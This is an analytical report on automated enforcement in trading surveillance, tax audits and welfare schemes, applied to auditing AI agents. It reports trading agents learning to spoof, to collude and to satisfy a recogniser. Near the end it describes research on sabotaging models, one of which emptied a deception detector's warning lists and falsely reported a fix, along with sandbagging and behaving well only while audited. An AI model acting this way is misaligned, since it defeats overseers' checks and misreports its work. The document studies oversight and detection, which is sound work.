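Traders often cancel orders for legitimate reasons, so American law defines spoofing by intent. Prosecutors have to show that the trader already meant to cancel the order when placing it. If somebody designed a trading algorithm to spoof, its design can be very good evidence of that intent.

Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the US ban on spoofing, used a program that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. The program also cancelled the large orders if anyone began to trade with them. Its programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work like decoys. On one exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. A jury convicted him in 2015 for trading in 2011, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

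A learning algorithm may leave no such evidence. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd trained a trading agent in a simulated market and rewarded it only for profit. The agent learned to spoof without being told to. Byrd then used a model that recognised spoofing to adjust the agent's rewards, and the agent stopped spoofing but remained profitable, though less so than before. This result is encouraging, but the agent learned to satisfy the recogniser, so in a real market the same training could teach an agent a form of spoofing that the recogniser misses.

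In civil cases, British market abuse law largely does not depend on intent. An order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted practice. This rule would cover an algorithm that learned to spoof on its own. But much depends on whether there was a legitimate reason for the order, and the firm may not know why the algorithm placed it.

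Regulators can also punish poor supervision. The rule that JPMorgan broke requires a firm to supervise its business diligently, and the CFTC does not have to prove any other violation. It could therefore penalise the bank without showing that any missing order was manipulative, or what anyone intended by it. The FCA similarly reminded firms in November 2026 that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

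### Collusion without an agreement

Supervision rules do not help if it is unclear whether the algorithms broke the law. US cartel law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and algorithms may learn to avoid competing without agreeing to.

Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $10 more than its price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3.3 units, the price rises by $6.67, and each earns about $11.10. If both hold back and buy only 2.5 units, the price rises by $5 and each earns $12.50. One of them could cheat by buying 3.75 units and earn about $14.10. But if the other responds by competing for the next two rounds, the cheater gains about $1.60 and then loses about $2.80. Both are therefore better off holding back, which makes the market price reflect less of what they know.

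In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a richer version of this market with reinforcement learning algorithms as traders. Such algorithms try different actions and come to favour those that have earned the most. They learned to earn more than they would have under competition, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude.

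Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways this happened. When other people's trading added little noise to prices, the algorithms learned strategies like the one in the example, in which an unusual price triggers a period of aggressive trading. When there was too much noise for that to work, they held back because of a mistake in how they learned. An algorithm that traded aggressively and lost money through bad luck would stop trying that strategy, even though it was profitable on average. All the algorithms profited if they all made this mistake.

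The debate began with consumer prices. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) reported that simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel replied in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that the way such an algorithm works gave no immediate reason for alarm, partly because it learns slowly. The algorithms in the 2020 study needed hundreds of thousands of rounds against the same opponents, and real markets rarely stay the same for that long.

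That objection is weaker for language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in their instructions affected how far above it prices rose. These were simulations too. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that when two stations competed, margins rose only once both appeared to have adopted pricing software. Securities markets are very different, with many more competing traders and constantly changing prices, so the risk there is plausible but unproven.

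If trading algorithms do collude, present surveillance would probably miss it. Every order would be genuine, and the algorithms would have no need to cancel any. To detect the collusion, an auditor would have to know how aggressively the algorithms would have traded under competition, which nobody observes. Investigators of human cartels often rely on messages between the members, but these algorithms would leave none.

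Holland argued that AI amplifies existing risks and does not introduce new ones. This fits spoofing well but is less convincing for collusion, because human traders can also hold back without an agreement, but only learning algorithms could do so without anyone at either firm knowing. Whether AI introduces new risks is becoming a more practical question. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in autumn 2026 that AI agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

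### Regulators' own AI agents

Regulators have started to use AI agents as well. In June, the FCA's chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that the FCA was exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day. The next month, a review of AI in retail finance recommended that the FCA build and adopt an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). By October, the FCA planned to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

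Workload is one reason regulators use AI. The FCA regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). In December 2026, Davis's *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* reported that other agencies were using AI to monitor financial exposures and communication.

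For now, the FCA intends to keep people in charge of the later steps in the enforcement chain. Rathi said in October that agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists would still make the difficult judgements, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). This is sensible, but it protects firms from false alarms much better than it protects markets from missed misconduct, because a specialist may never see a suspicious pattern that an agent acting as first responder has dismissed.

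Little public evidence shows how much these tools help. Rathi's June speech gave no error rates or time savings. Nasdaq reported in 2024 that analysts who tried a generative AI tool for investigating suspicious trades estimated that it cut their investigation time by 33%. But Nasdaq sells surveillance software, and the analysts' estimate does not measure whether they reached better decisions. The FCA could provide stronger evidence by running its agents alongside the existing system for a few months and having people review a sample of the cases that both had dismissed.

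### What AI oversight can and cannot borrow

The easiest lesson to copy from trade surveillance is to check that the monitoring system receives every record. If a developer's servers record a million agent runs in a week, the monitoring system should have received a million logs, and somebody should explain any difference. METR did a version of this check when it traced random messages back through OpenAI's records. Anthropic might have found its overlooked transcripts sooner with a similar count. The check requires no AI and no agreement about what a violation is, but the number of runs has to come from a source other than the monitoring system.

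The developer should pay particular attention to agents that reach the outside world by an unusual route. JPMorgan and Firm C both failed to monitor clients with direct connections to an exchange. The AI equivalent might be agents that run on a customer's own computers, or in a test environment that the usual monitoring does not cover.

A duty to supervise could also work for AI. A law could require developers to show that their monitors receive complete data and that each alert can fire, and penalise them if they cannot, whether or not an agent has caused harm. Regulators would not have to prove what a model intended. Regular checks would matter more than the size of the penalty, since gaps in JPMorgan's surveillance of trading on one exchange lasted about seven years in one of the world's most closely supervised industries.

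Other advantages of financial markets will be harder to reproduce. An order has a price, a quantity, a time and a side (buy or sell), and these mean the same thing to everyone. Agents' logs vary between developers, and much of their text is the agent's own account of its work. An exchange also keeps a record that the trader cannot edit, while a developer usually holds the only complete log of what its agents did.

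Exchanges know which member is responsible for each order. An AI agent may start other agents, pass work to another company's model or act through a customer's account, so finding out whose agent broke a rule can take some investigation. Although spoofing is hard to prove, regulators and courts have spent years working out what it looks like. No comparable body of decisions exists on when an agent has exceeded its instructions or misled a user, so auditor models have few settled cases to learn from.

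Finally, several organisations monitor the same trades. Firm A's system had produced no alerts for three years when the FCA, using its own copy of the data, asked why the firm had not reported a suspicious trade. Regulators do not receive copies of AI agents' logs, so a developer whose monitor had failed in the same way could not expect a regulator to ask about a missed incident.

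## Automated enforcement in tax administration

Market regulators publish little about how many of their alerts are correct. Tax authorities publish more, because every audit ends with a recorded decision to change the tax return or leave it alone. They have also used computers in enforcement for decades, against millions of people.

Tax agencies use computers to choose whom to audit and to decide what someone owes. When a computer selects someone for an audit, a person usually examines the case afterward. Poorly chosen audits waste staff time, burden honest taxpayers and may fall unfairly on one group. A wrong decision about what someone owes charges them money they do not owe, or stops a payment they live on.

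### Random audits as training data

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about one in 190 individual tax returns for 2014. To help choose which returns to audit, it scores them by how likely an audit is to find a problem. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the IRS's current score for individual returns depends on the National Research Program, a series of audits of randomly chosen taxpayers.

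Examiners check these returns almost line by line, regardless of their scores. The IRS can then compare what each taxpayer reported with what an examiner thinks the taxpayer should have reported, and work out which features of a return tend to go with large errors. It can score everyone else's returns for those features, using an exact formula that it keeps secret.

Ordinary audits make poor training data because the IRS sees results only for the returns it chose. Suppose a tax office has always audited restaurants and finds errors in 40% of their returns. Builders make errors in 60% of theirs, but the office has never audited a builder. A scoring model trained on past audits would keep selecting restaurants, and each new batch of errors would seem to confirm the choice. A few hundred random audits of each trade would show that builders make errors more often.

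Random audits are expensive, and made up only about 2% of audits for 2014. They also miss some of what taxpayers hide. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the IRS adjusts for this, which raises its estimate of the tax individuals failed to report for 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. A scoring model trained on random audits therefore learns to find what examiners can find, and may learn little about income that leaves no records.

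Some of the IRS's newer models do not use audit results. They learn how the lines of a tax return normally relate to each other and flag returns that do not fit, such as one with an unusual deduction for the income reported. These models can flag unusual returns that are correct and miss cheating that is common enough to look normal. In a pilot of one such model for individual returns, audits brought in more tax per hour of work, but a larger share of them resulted in no change. At the time of TIGTA's report, the IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

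### Racial disparity and the choice of what to predict

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although the IRS does not ask taxpayers their race or use race to select audits. The estimate is based on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, some 780,000 ordinary audits and nearly 72,000 random ones.

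As nobody had recorded the taxpayers' race, the researchers estimated the probability that each was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method uses Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

odds = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common a name or neighbourhood is among Black people with how common it is among others. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, so the odds that a random person is Black are 0.136. If someone's first name is twice as common among Black people, their surname three times as common and their neighbourhood four times as common, multiplying the odds by these ratios gives 3.27, or a 77% probability that the person is Black. This multiplication assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true.

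Elzayn and colleagues used two methods to turn these probabilities into audit rates. The first counts the person in the example as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It gave audit rates of 1.24% and 0.43%, a ratio of 2.9, but tends to understate the gap because it blurs the two groups. The second fits a straight line to show how the audit rate rises with the probability of being Black. It gave the ratio of 4.7, but tends to overstate the gap because names and neighbourhoods are also related to income, which itself affects audits. The researchers checked both tendencies against about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina, where voter records include race, and the results support treating the two ratios as lower and upper limits.

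Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants, and a difference remained even among those who had underreported similar amounts of tax. About a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers.

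The researchers traced much of the difference to the IRS's choice of what to predict. Its main program for auditing EITC claimants looks for credits that people should not have received, rather than all the tax they failed to pay. Suppose one taxpayer wrongly claims a child who lived elsewhere and receives $3,000 too much. Another hides most of the income from a business, receiving $2,000 in undue credit and avoiding $10,000 of tax. A model that predicts overclaimed credits ranks the first taxpayer higher, while one that predicts total underreporting ranks the second higher. Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, and the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

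Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate both choices. Black claimants faced more audits than others if the model predicted overclaimed credits, and fewer if it predicted total underreported tax. The second model would have found more unpaid tax with the same number of audits, but each audit would have cost more, because checking a business's income takes more work than asking for proof that a child lives at an address. Data quality also seems to explain part of the gap, since records about children may predict errors less well for Black families, though the evidence for this is weaker.

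A related choice is whether the model predicts that an error exists or how large it is. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the IRS's selection algorithm has historically been a classifier, which predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. Such a model can give a $200 error the same weight as a $20,000 error.

### The IRS's response and unanswered letters

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. By September, internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. In its second letter, the IRS (2023) promised substantially fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and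 was testing two other ways to select cases.

A year after the first letter, GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) identified a problem with how the IRS judged the automated system that selects about 81% of the audits in the division that checks these credits. The IRS mainly used the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the return as it was. A low rate is supposed to mean that the system picks people who broke the rules, but the rate also falls when taxpayers don't answer the IRS's letters, because the IRS then normally withholds the credit and records the audit as a change.

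Between 25% and 36% of the system's audits from 2017 to 2022 ended without a reply from the taxpayer. If 60 out of 100 audits found an error, 10 found none and 30 got no reply, the IRS would report a no-change rate of 10%, although about 14% of the audits that got a reply found no error. Because the division uses past results to plan its audits, it could come to select more of the kinds of taxpayer who do not reply. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply than others. People on low incomes also move more often, and may find it harder to understand a letter or document their expenses.

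Officials told GAO that earlier research had not suggested that many people who failed to reply were entitled to the credit. That may be true, but the IRS cannot confirm it from audits those people never answered. GAO also found that some of the system's risk scores varied by sex and had not changed since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including excluding unanswered audits from the no-change rate. GAO's tracking page lists no confirmed action on any of them.

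### Large partnerships

The IRS has also used AI to look at the high end of the income scale. Large American partnerships can have many layers of owners. Between 2011 and 2023, the number with assets of at least $10 million more than doubled, while the share the IRS audited fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%.

TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) examined a program that used machine learning to help select large partnerships for audit. The model analysed 282,884 partnership returns for 2021 and picked out 1,617 of the largest. Specialists narrowed these down to 78, and related transactions brought the number selected for audit to 82. By the end of 2025, the IRS had closed 36 of the cases, making no changes in 33 of them (92%).

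This is a poor result so far, but it may improve. The IRS says that audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner, and 46 cases were still open or waiting for an examiner. If all 46 led to changes, the final no-change rate would be 40%, somewhat better than the 47% for all partnership audits for the same year. A return that passes an audit may also still be wrong. Tracing money through layers of partnerships is hard, and the division that does it lost more than a fifth of its staff in 2025. The no-change rate could therefore reflect poor choices by the model or problems that the examiners missed.

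The IRS also ran the model only once, so the model never scored 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023. Partnerships whose accounting year does not follow the calendar year can file later than others, and TIGTA warned that this gave them a chance to avoid a layer of review. The IRS agreed to run the selection several times a year.

In a separate project, enforcement failed after detection had worked. The IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets contained discrepancies. It got no answer from 163 of them and rejected the answers of another 182. It then audited none of the 345, because it was short of staff and the legal deadline was approaching. These partnerships lost nothing, whereas a family claiming a tax credit usually loses the money if it doesn't answer.

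### What automated selection has gained

Automation has benefits in tax administration. When the IRS automated the sorting of individual returns for examination, it moved 14 employees to conducting audits, which it estimates could bring in another $26.1 million a year. In Italy, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2022) estimated from past records that replacing the least productive tenth of audits of sole traders with ones chosen by machine learning would raise the evasion detected by as much as 38%. Better selection also means that fewer honest taxpayers are audited.

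Both figures are estimates, and TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for showing whether its AI models do better than the methods they replaced. But the agency is relying on them more. It had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then it had also lost more than a quarter of its tax examiners and revenue officers, according to an earlier GAO report. Money (2026) reports that the IRS plans to use more AI and fewer human auditors.

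*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that people generally reported more income after a face-to-face audit, but that mail audits sometimes made later compliance worse. Mail audits are cheap and easy to automate, so an agency that counts only the tax each audit recovers could do too many of them.

### Italy's sector studies

The IRS keeps its selection rules secret to make them harder to game. Italy instead disclosed its rules for small businesses and the self-employed. From 1998 its tax authority used statistical models, called sector studies, to predict a business's revenue from its costs, workforce, premises and location. A business that declared at least the predicted amount was exempt from audits based on the sector study, though it could still be audited for other reasons.

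Businesses could find out the figure before filing by entering their details into Gerico, a free program the authority released each year. If a shop owner planned to declare €80,000 and Gerico predicted €100,000, the owner could raise the declaration to €100,000 and avoid suspicion, even if the shop had taken €130,000.

Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied more than 26 million of these filings from 2007 to 2016. Declared revenue clustered sharply just above the predicted amount. Between 2007 and 2010, more than nine times as many filings fell within one percentage point above it as the researchers would have expected without the exemption.

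The businesses probably adjusted their declarations rather than their sales, because the program came out months after the tax year ended. Clustering was also stronger in places with more tax evasion, by most of the twelve measures the researchers tried, and in trades that sell directly to consumers, where a business customer's records are less often available to expose a false figure. Some businesses may also have manipulated the details they entered. In 2007 the authority sent letters to reduce such manipulation, threatening a thorough audit if the anomalies reappeared the next year, according to *Taxpaying Response of Small Firms to an Increased Probability of Audit*.

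Publishing the figure may still have raised more tax than keeping it secret would have, although this looks like a clear case of gaming, the problem studied in research on strategic classification. The shop owner in the example still hides €30,000, but declares €20,000 more than planned. Another owner with the same takings, who would have declared €115,000 out of caution, can safely declare only €100,000. Whether the authority gains depends on how many owners there are of each kind.

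Di Gregorio and colleagues tested this using a reform that began in 2011. It promised businesses that met the predicted amount and some other conditions more protection from audits, and encouraged the authority to focus more on the rest. Italy introduced the reform in different trades at different times, so the researchers could compare trades that had it with trades that did not yet. As expected, businesses that had been below the threshold declared more, while those above it became less compliant relative to others. Overall, reported revenue rose by about 12% and reported profits by 16.2% over six years.

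The conclusion that disclosure beat secrecy depends on a mathematical model, because Italy never ran a secret version of the scheme for comparison. The rise in profits is still good evidence that a rule people game can improve compliance on average. It did so here because businesses had to pay tax on the extra income to satisfy the rule. An AI agent that learns which words to avoid in its log can satisfy a rule without giving up anything comparable.

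Italy replaced the sector studies with reliability indices, known as ISA, from the 2018 tax year, according to the official guide *Gli indici sintetici di affidabilità fiscale* (2019). Each business now gets a score from 1 to 10. Rewards, including easier VAT refunds, begin at a score of 8, as Agenzia delle Entrate's *Nuovi Indici sintetici di affidabilità (Isa)* (2019) explains. Businesses can still aim for a target, because the law lets them declare extra income to raise their score and qualify for the rewards, as the builders' association ANCE (2019) told its members.

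The newer complaint, from Fabio Sartori's *Da affidabilità a presunzione*, is that using the scores as a basis for tax assessments turns an index for selecting cases into an automatic presumption of evasion. A business with a low score would then have to prove that it had not earned the missing income. Three welfare schemes show what can happen when a government makes this change on a large scale.

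### Robodebt in Australia

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported with tax office records, which often gave only a yearly total. In the scheme, later known as Robodebt, a computer divided that total evenly across 26 fortnights and treated any difference from the reported income as a sign of overpayment.

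Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the second half. Their average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would flag A$1,000 of apparently unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights they were on benefits. The calculation is right for people with a steady income all year, but many people on benefits don't have one, and that is often why they need benefits.

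Before Robodebt, staff investigated such differences and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain them, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If recipients did not reply or could not find the records, the department used the average and demanded the money.

A federal court later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal also ruled against individual debts. The government did not challenge those rulings in court, where a defeat would have affected everybody, and continued with the other cases.

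The Australian government stopped relying on income averaging alone to calculate welfare debts in November 2019, days before it conceded in court that one woman's debt was unlawful. The following year it promised refunds and settled a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also pays parents a childcare allowance. Parents received the money in advance, but had to pay part of the cost themselves and be able to document all of it. For years the authority read the law as all or nothing. If a parent received €9,000 towards childcare costing €10,000, but could prove paying only €700 of the remaining €1,000, the authority could demand the whole €9,000 back.

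Automation mainly influenced which parents were investigated. A model scored applications for risk, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores but were not given the reasons for those scores. In other cases, officials who suspected a childminding agency stopped the allowance of all its customers, assuming that most were probably cheating.

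Parents then had to prove that they had met every requirement, often without knowing which document was missing. The authority also classed many as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused them the usual instalment plans. Some lost their homes. More than 40,000 parents have since been recognised as victims.

The courts upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when the highest administrative court reversed its position. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, blaming parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. The model helped select the families who were ruined, but officials could have ruined the same families without a computer, because the harshest step was a legal interpretation that people chose and judges approved.

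### British child benefit and travel records

British families can generally keep receiving child benefit for up to eight weeks abroad. In 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used the Home Office's travel records to look for parents who had left the country and apparently not come back. A pilot had saved about £17 million, and the government expected a larger version to save £350 million over five years.

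The travel records were incomplete. A family from Northern Ireland could fly abroad from Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across a border without passport checks, so the records showed a departure but no return. Some people had booked a flight and never boarded it. In the pilot, HMRC first checked whether a parent was still on a British employer's payroll, but it dropped that check to save time when it expanded the scheme.

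HMRC wrote to about 23,500 families to ask for evidence that they lived in the country, and suspended their payments before they had a chance to answer. Thousands turned out to have been entitled to the money.

Journalists at The Detail and The Guardian reported the errors in October 2025, within weeks of the expansion. HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it would in future give families a month to reply before stopping their payments. These changes made the scheme much safer while still allowing HMRC to use travel records, and the payroll check required only one more comparison with data that HMRC already held.

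### One wrong assumption, repeated in every case

Each scheme applied one assumption to everyone it checked. In Australia, the assumption was that people earn the same amount every fortnight; in Britain, that someone with no recorded return is still abroad; and in the Netherlands, that a gap in the paperwork cancelled the whole claim. An automated rule repeats its mistake for every family in the same position, and can do so on the same day, whereas a caseworker who makes a mistake about one family may get the next one right, and a colleague may disagree.

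Missing data can cause false alarms or missed violations, depending on how the rule treats a missing record. HMRC found violations that had not happened when the Home Office's records lacked a return journey. In securities surveillance, JPMorgan's systems did not receive its orders, so possible violations went undetected.

The burden of proof determines how many false alarms become debts. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, of whom 600 owe money and 400 do not. If the agency has to prove each debt, most of the 400 should not be charged. If those flagged have to disprove the debt, and 30% of the 400 fail to because they moved house or lost their payslips, 120 people will pay money they do not owe.

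It also makes the system look better than it is. The agency's records show 720 confirmed debts out of 1,000 flags, although only 600 are real. If the agency uses those records to train or judge its next model, the model will seem to improve whenever it flags more people who cannot defend themselves. GAO found the same problem in the IRS's no-change rate.

Asking the accused for proof can be fair. Tax authorities expect businesses to keep receipts because nobody else has them, and an authority that had to prove every expense false would collect little tax. Asking for proof becomes unfair when the authority could check the fact more easily than the accused can, as HMRC could with its own payroll data, or when people had no reason to keep the evidence. It is also much harsher if the authority imposes the penalty before the accused can provide the proof.

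A wrong assumption can go uncorrected for years because each person sees only their own case. An Australian who won at the tribunal had one debt cancelled, but other recipients had no easy way to learn that the same reasoning applied to them. The department could see the whole pattern, but its budget depended on the debts. The British error came out much faster, perhaps because parents could easily explain that they still lived in the homes they had supposedly left.

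### When the accused is a company's AI system

A developer accused by an auditor model can defend itself much more easily than a welfare recipient can. The developer can search its logs and answer within minutes, without having to find a payslip from five years ago. It also has lawyers and often knows more about the technology than the regulator does. If the auditor made the same mistake about thousands of agents, their developer would see all the cases together and could challenge the assumption behind them.

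It is reasonable to reverse part of the burden of proof for a large developer. A regulator could presume a violation if the developer cannot produce the log of an agent's run, because the developer controls the log and might otherwise gain by losing it. The danger with a well-defended party is closer to the one in the partnership audits, where examiners may find nothing because the evidence is so complex. Krishnan's experiment also suggested that an auditor model can abandon a correct finding when it receives a quick and fluent answer.

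The same presumption could be very unfair to a small developer that builds its product on another company's model. The supplier may hold the only complete log and delete it after a month. The developer may have one engineer and no lawyer, and it will see only its own case, like the Australians who each received a single debt. If the developer pays a small fine because contesting it would cost more, the auditor's records will show another confirmed violation.

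Users have the least power. If a monitor stops a customer's agent in the middle of a task, the sanction has already happened, and some of OpenAI's customers cannot resume the conversation or get a detailed explanation. A business that depends on the agent could lose a day's work to a false alarm. The British remedy would be hard to copy in full, because a month's notice would not stop an agent that is deleting a database. But the monitor could make the stop brief and reversible while somebody checks the case, and the developer could avoid counting a stop as correct just because the user didn't respond.

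A regulator would also have to decide what its auditor should look for. The IRS could cheaply check by mail whether a child lived with a parent, but tracing hidden income or the layers of a partnership was expensive. An AI regulator that judged its auditor by the number of violations confirmed per hour could similarly end up pursuing missing paperwork at small firms instead of a large developer's agent that has learned to hide what it does. Weighting each violation by the harm it could cause would counter this, though harm is much harder to measure than unpaid tax.

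## Testing and correcting an automated enforcer

An enforcer's own statistics include the cases it flagged and the flags that people confirmed, but not the violations it missed. Suppose an auditor model flags 1,000 runs in a month and reviewers confirm 800 of them. The auditor caught 80% of the violations if agents broke the rule 1,000 times that month, but only 10% if they broke it 8,000 times, and its statistics would be the same in both cases.

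Anthropic's scan of 141,000 transcripts overlooked a set containing a fourth break-in. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the original scan provided, but Claude would never have seen an incident that left none of the expected signs.

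Such gaps can last a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. British firms used untested trading alerts for even longer.

An operator can find some errors without ground truth. For example, the consistency floor detects cases where two models accept both a claim and its opposite, but it does not reveal errors that are consistent. To find those, the operator needs information from outside the enforcer, which can come from planting violations, having people read random cases, inviting outside reviewers, or letting the accused contest findings.

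### Known-violation tests

In a known-violation test, testers mix cases they know to be violations with ordinary ones and count how many of the violations the enforcer catches. They also need to include innocent cases that resemble violations, because otherwise an enforcer that flagged everything would get a perfect score. They should follow each planted case through the later filters and human review, since either can dismiss a violation that the enforcer caught.

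Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two benign versions for comparison. In one example, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that searched AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur set the program's lists of warning signs to empty, so the program ran but could no longer detect anything, and then reported that it had fixed the problem.

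An automated auditing agent tested the five models with about 700 different starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with scores and a summary report for each model. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Even someone who knew there were three saboteurs would have had a one-in-ten chance of guessing all five correctly.

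The automated auditor on its own identified only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but it did not flag them in its summary reports, and their average scores were similar to those of the benign models. Bowman found these two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

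Averaging easily hides rare violations. If 2,100 transcripts have an average score of 3 and 20 of them rise from 3 to 9, the average goes up by less than 0.06. An operator could avoid this with little effort by having someone read the worst transcripts for each model, whatever the average is.

Comparing the saboteurs with the benign models was harder than a real audit in one way. Both benign models behaved worse than the version of Claude that Anthropic was selling, so the saboteurs stood out less. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with that version.

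In most other ways, the planted saboteurs were easier to catch than a real one might be. Nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing, and some stated their goal in their reasoning. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. A model that recognised the audit could behave well until it was over. A model that worked slightly below its ability would leave no incriminating transcript, so an auditor would have to compare its average performance with that ability. Anthropic's auditing agents had not yet shown that they could do this well.

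The UK AI Security Institute tried ten ways of detecting planted sandbagging, with mixed success. Its paper *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* cautions that real sandbagging may look different and could even be easier to detect.

Planted cases also cover only the violations the tester thinks of. A tester who thinks of data theft as a large upload will plant large uploads, and the auditor may have learned to look for the same thing. Using real past violations helps, but only those that somebody found are available. For example, the four incidents that Anthropic's wider search found again all happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so a search could find all four and still be poor at finding a different kind of break-in.

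Planted logs are easy to reuse after each update to the auditor, but they stop being a useful test if the developer tunes the auditor on them. Someone other than the developer should therefore write new ones regularly and keep them secret. Agents specially trained to sabotage take much more effort, and testers have to run them on copies of real systems so that they can't do real damage, such as deleting a database.

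### Random human checks

People can also look for missed violations by reading a random sample of cases, including ones the auditor did not flag. The IRS's random tax audits and the back-checks of pollution readings in Gujarat served this purpose. Unlike planted cases, a random sample can contain violations nobody had thought of.

Suppose that people find n violations in such a sample and the auditor turns out to have caught them all. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is

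(1 − m)^n

If an auditor misses a fraction m of all violations, the chance that it catches every one of n randomly chosen violations falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the auditor misses none of 300 randomly chosen violations, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The approximation is poor for very small samples, which need the exact formula. By that formula, catching three out of three saboteurs would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% at the same confidence level, even if the three had been a random sample of all possible saboteurs. For four out of four incidents, the upper limit is 53%.

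The 300 cases have to be violations, and finding them takes a lot of work when violations are rare. If one run in a thousand breaks the rule, people would have to read about 300,000 runs to find 300. At ten minutes each, this would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

Reading only unflagged runs takes less work but shows less. In the earlier example of a million runs, the auditor caught 800 violations, missed 200 and left about 949,000 runs unflagged. If reviewers read 300 of those and found no violations, they could conclude that fewer than 1% were violations. But 1% of 949,000 is about 9,500 missed violations, so the auditor might have caught only about 8% of the total. To show that it had missed no more than about 200, the reviewers would have to read about 14,000 unflagged runs and find no violations.

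The operator can find more missed violations by sampling more heavily from runs that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This does not help with violations that the auditor scored as clearly harmless, so the operator also has to choose part of the sample without regard to score.

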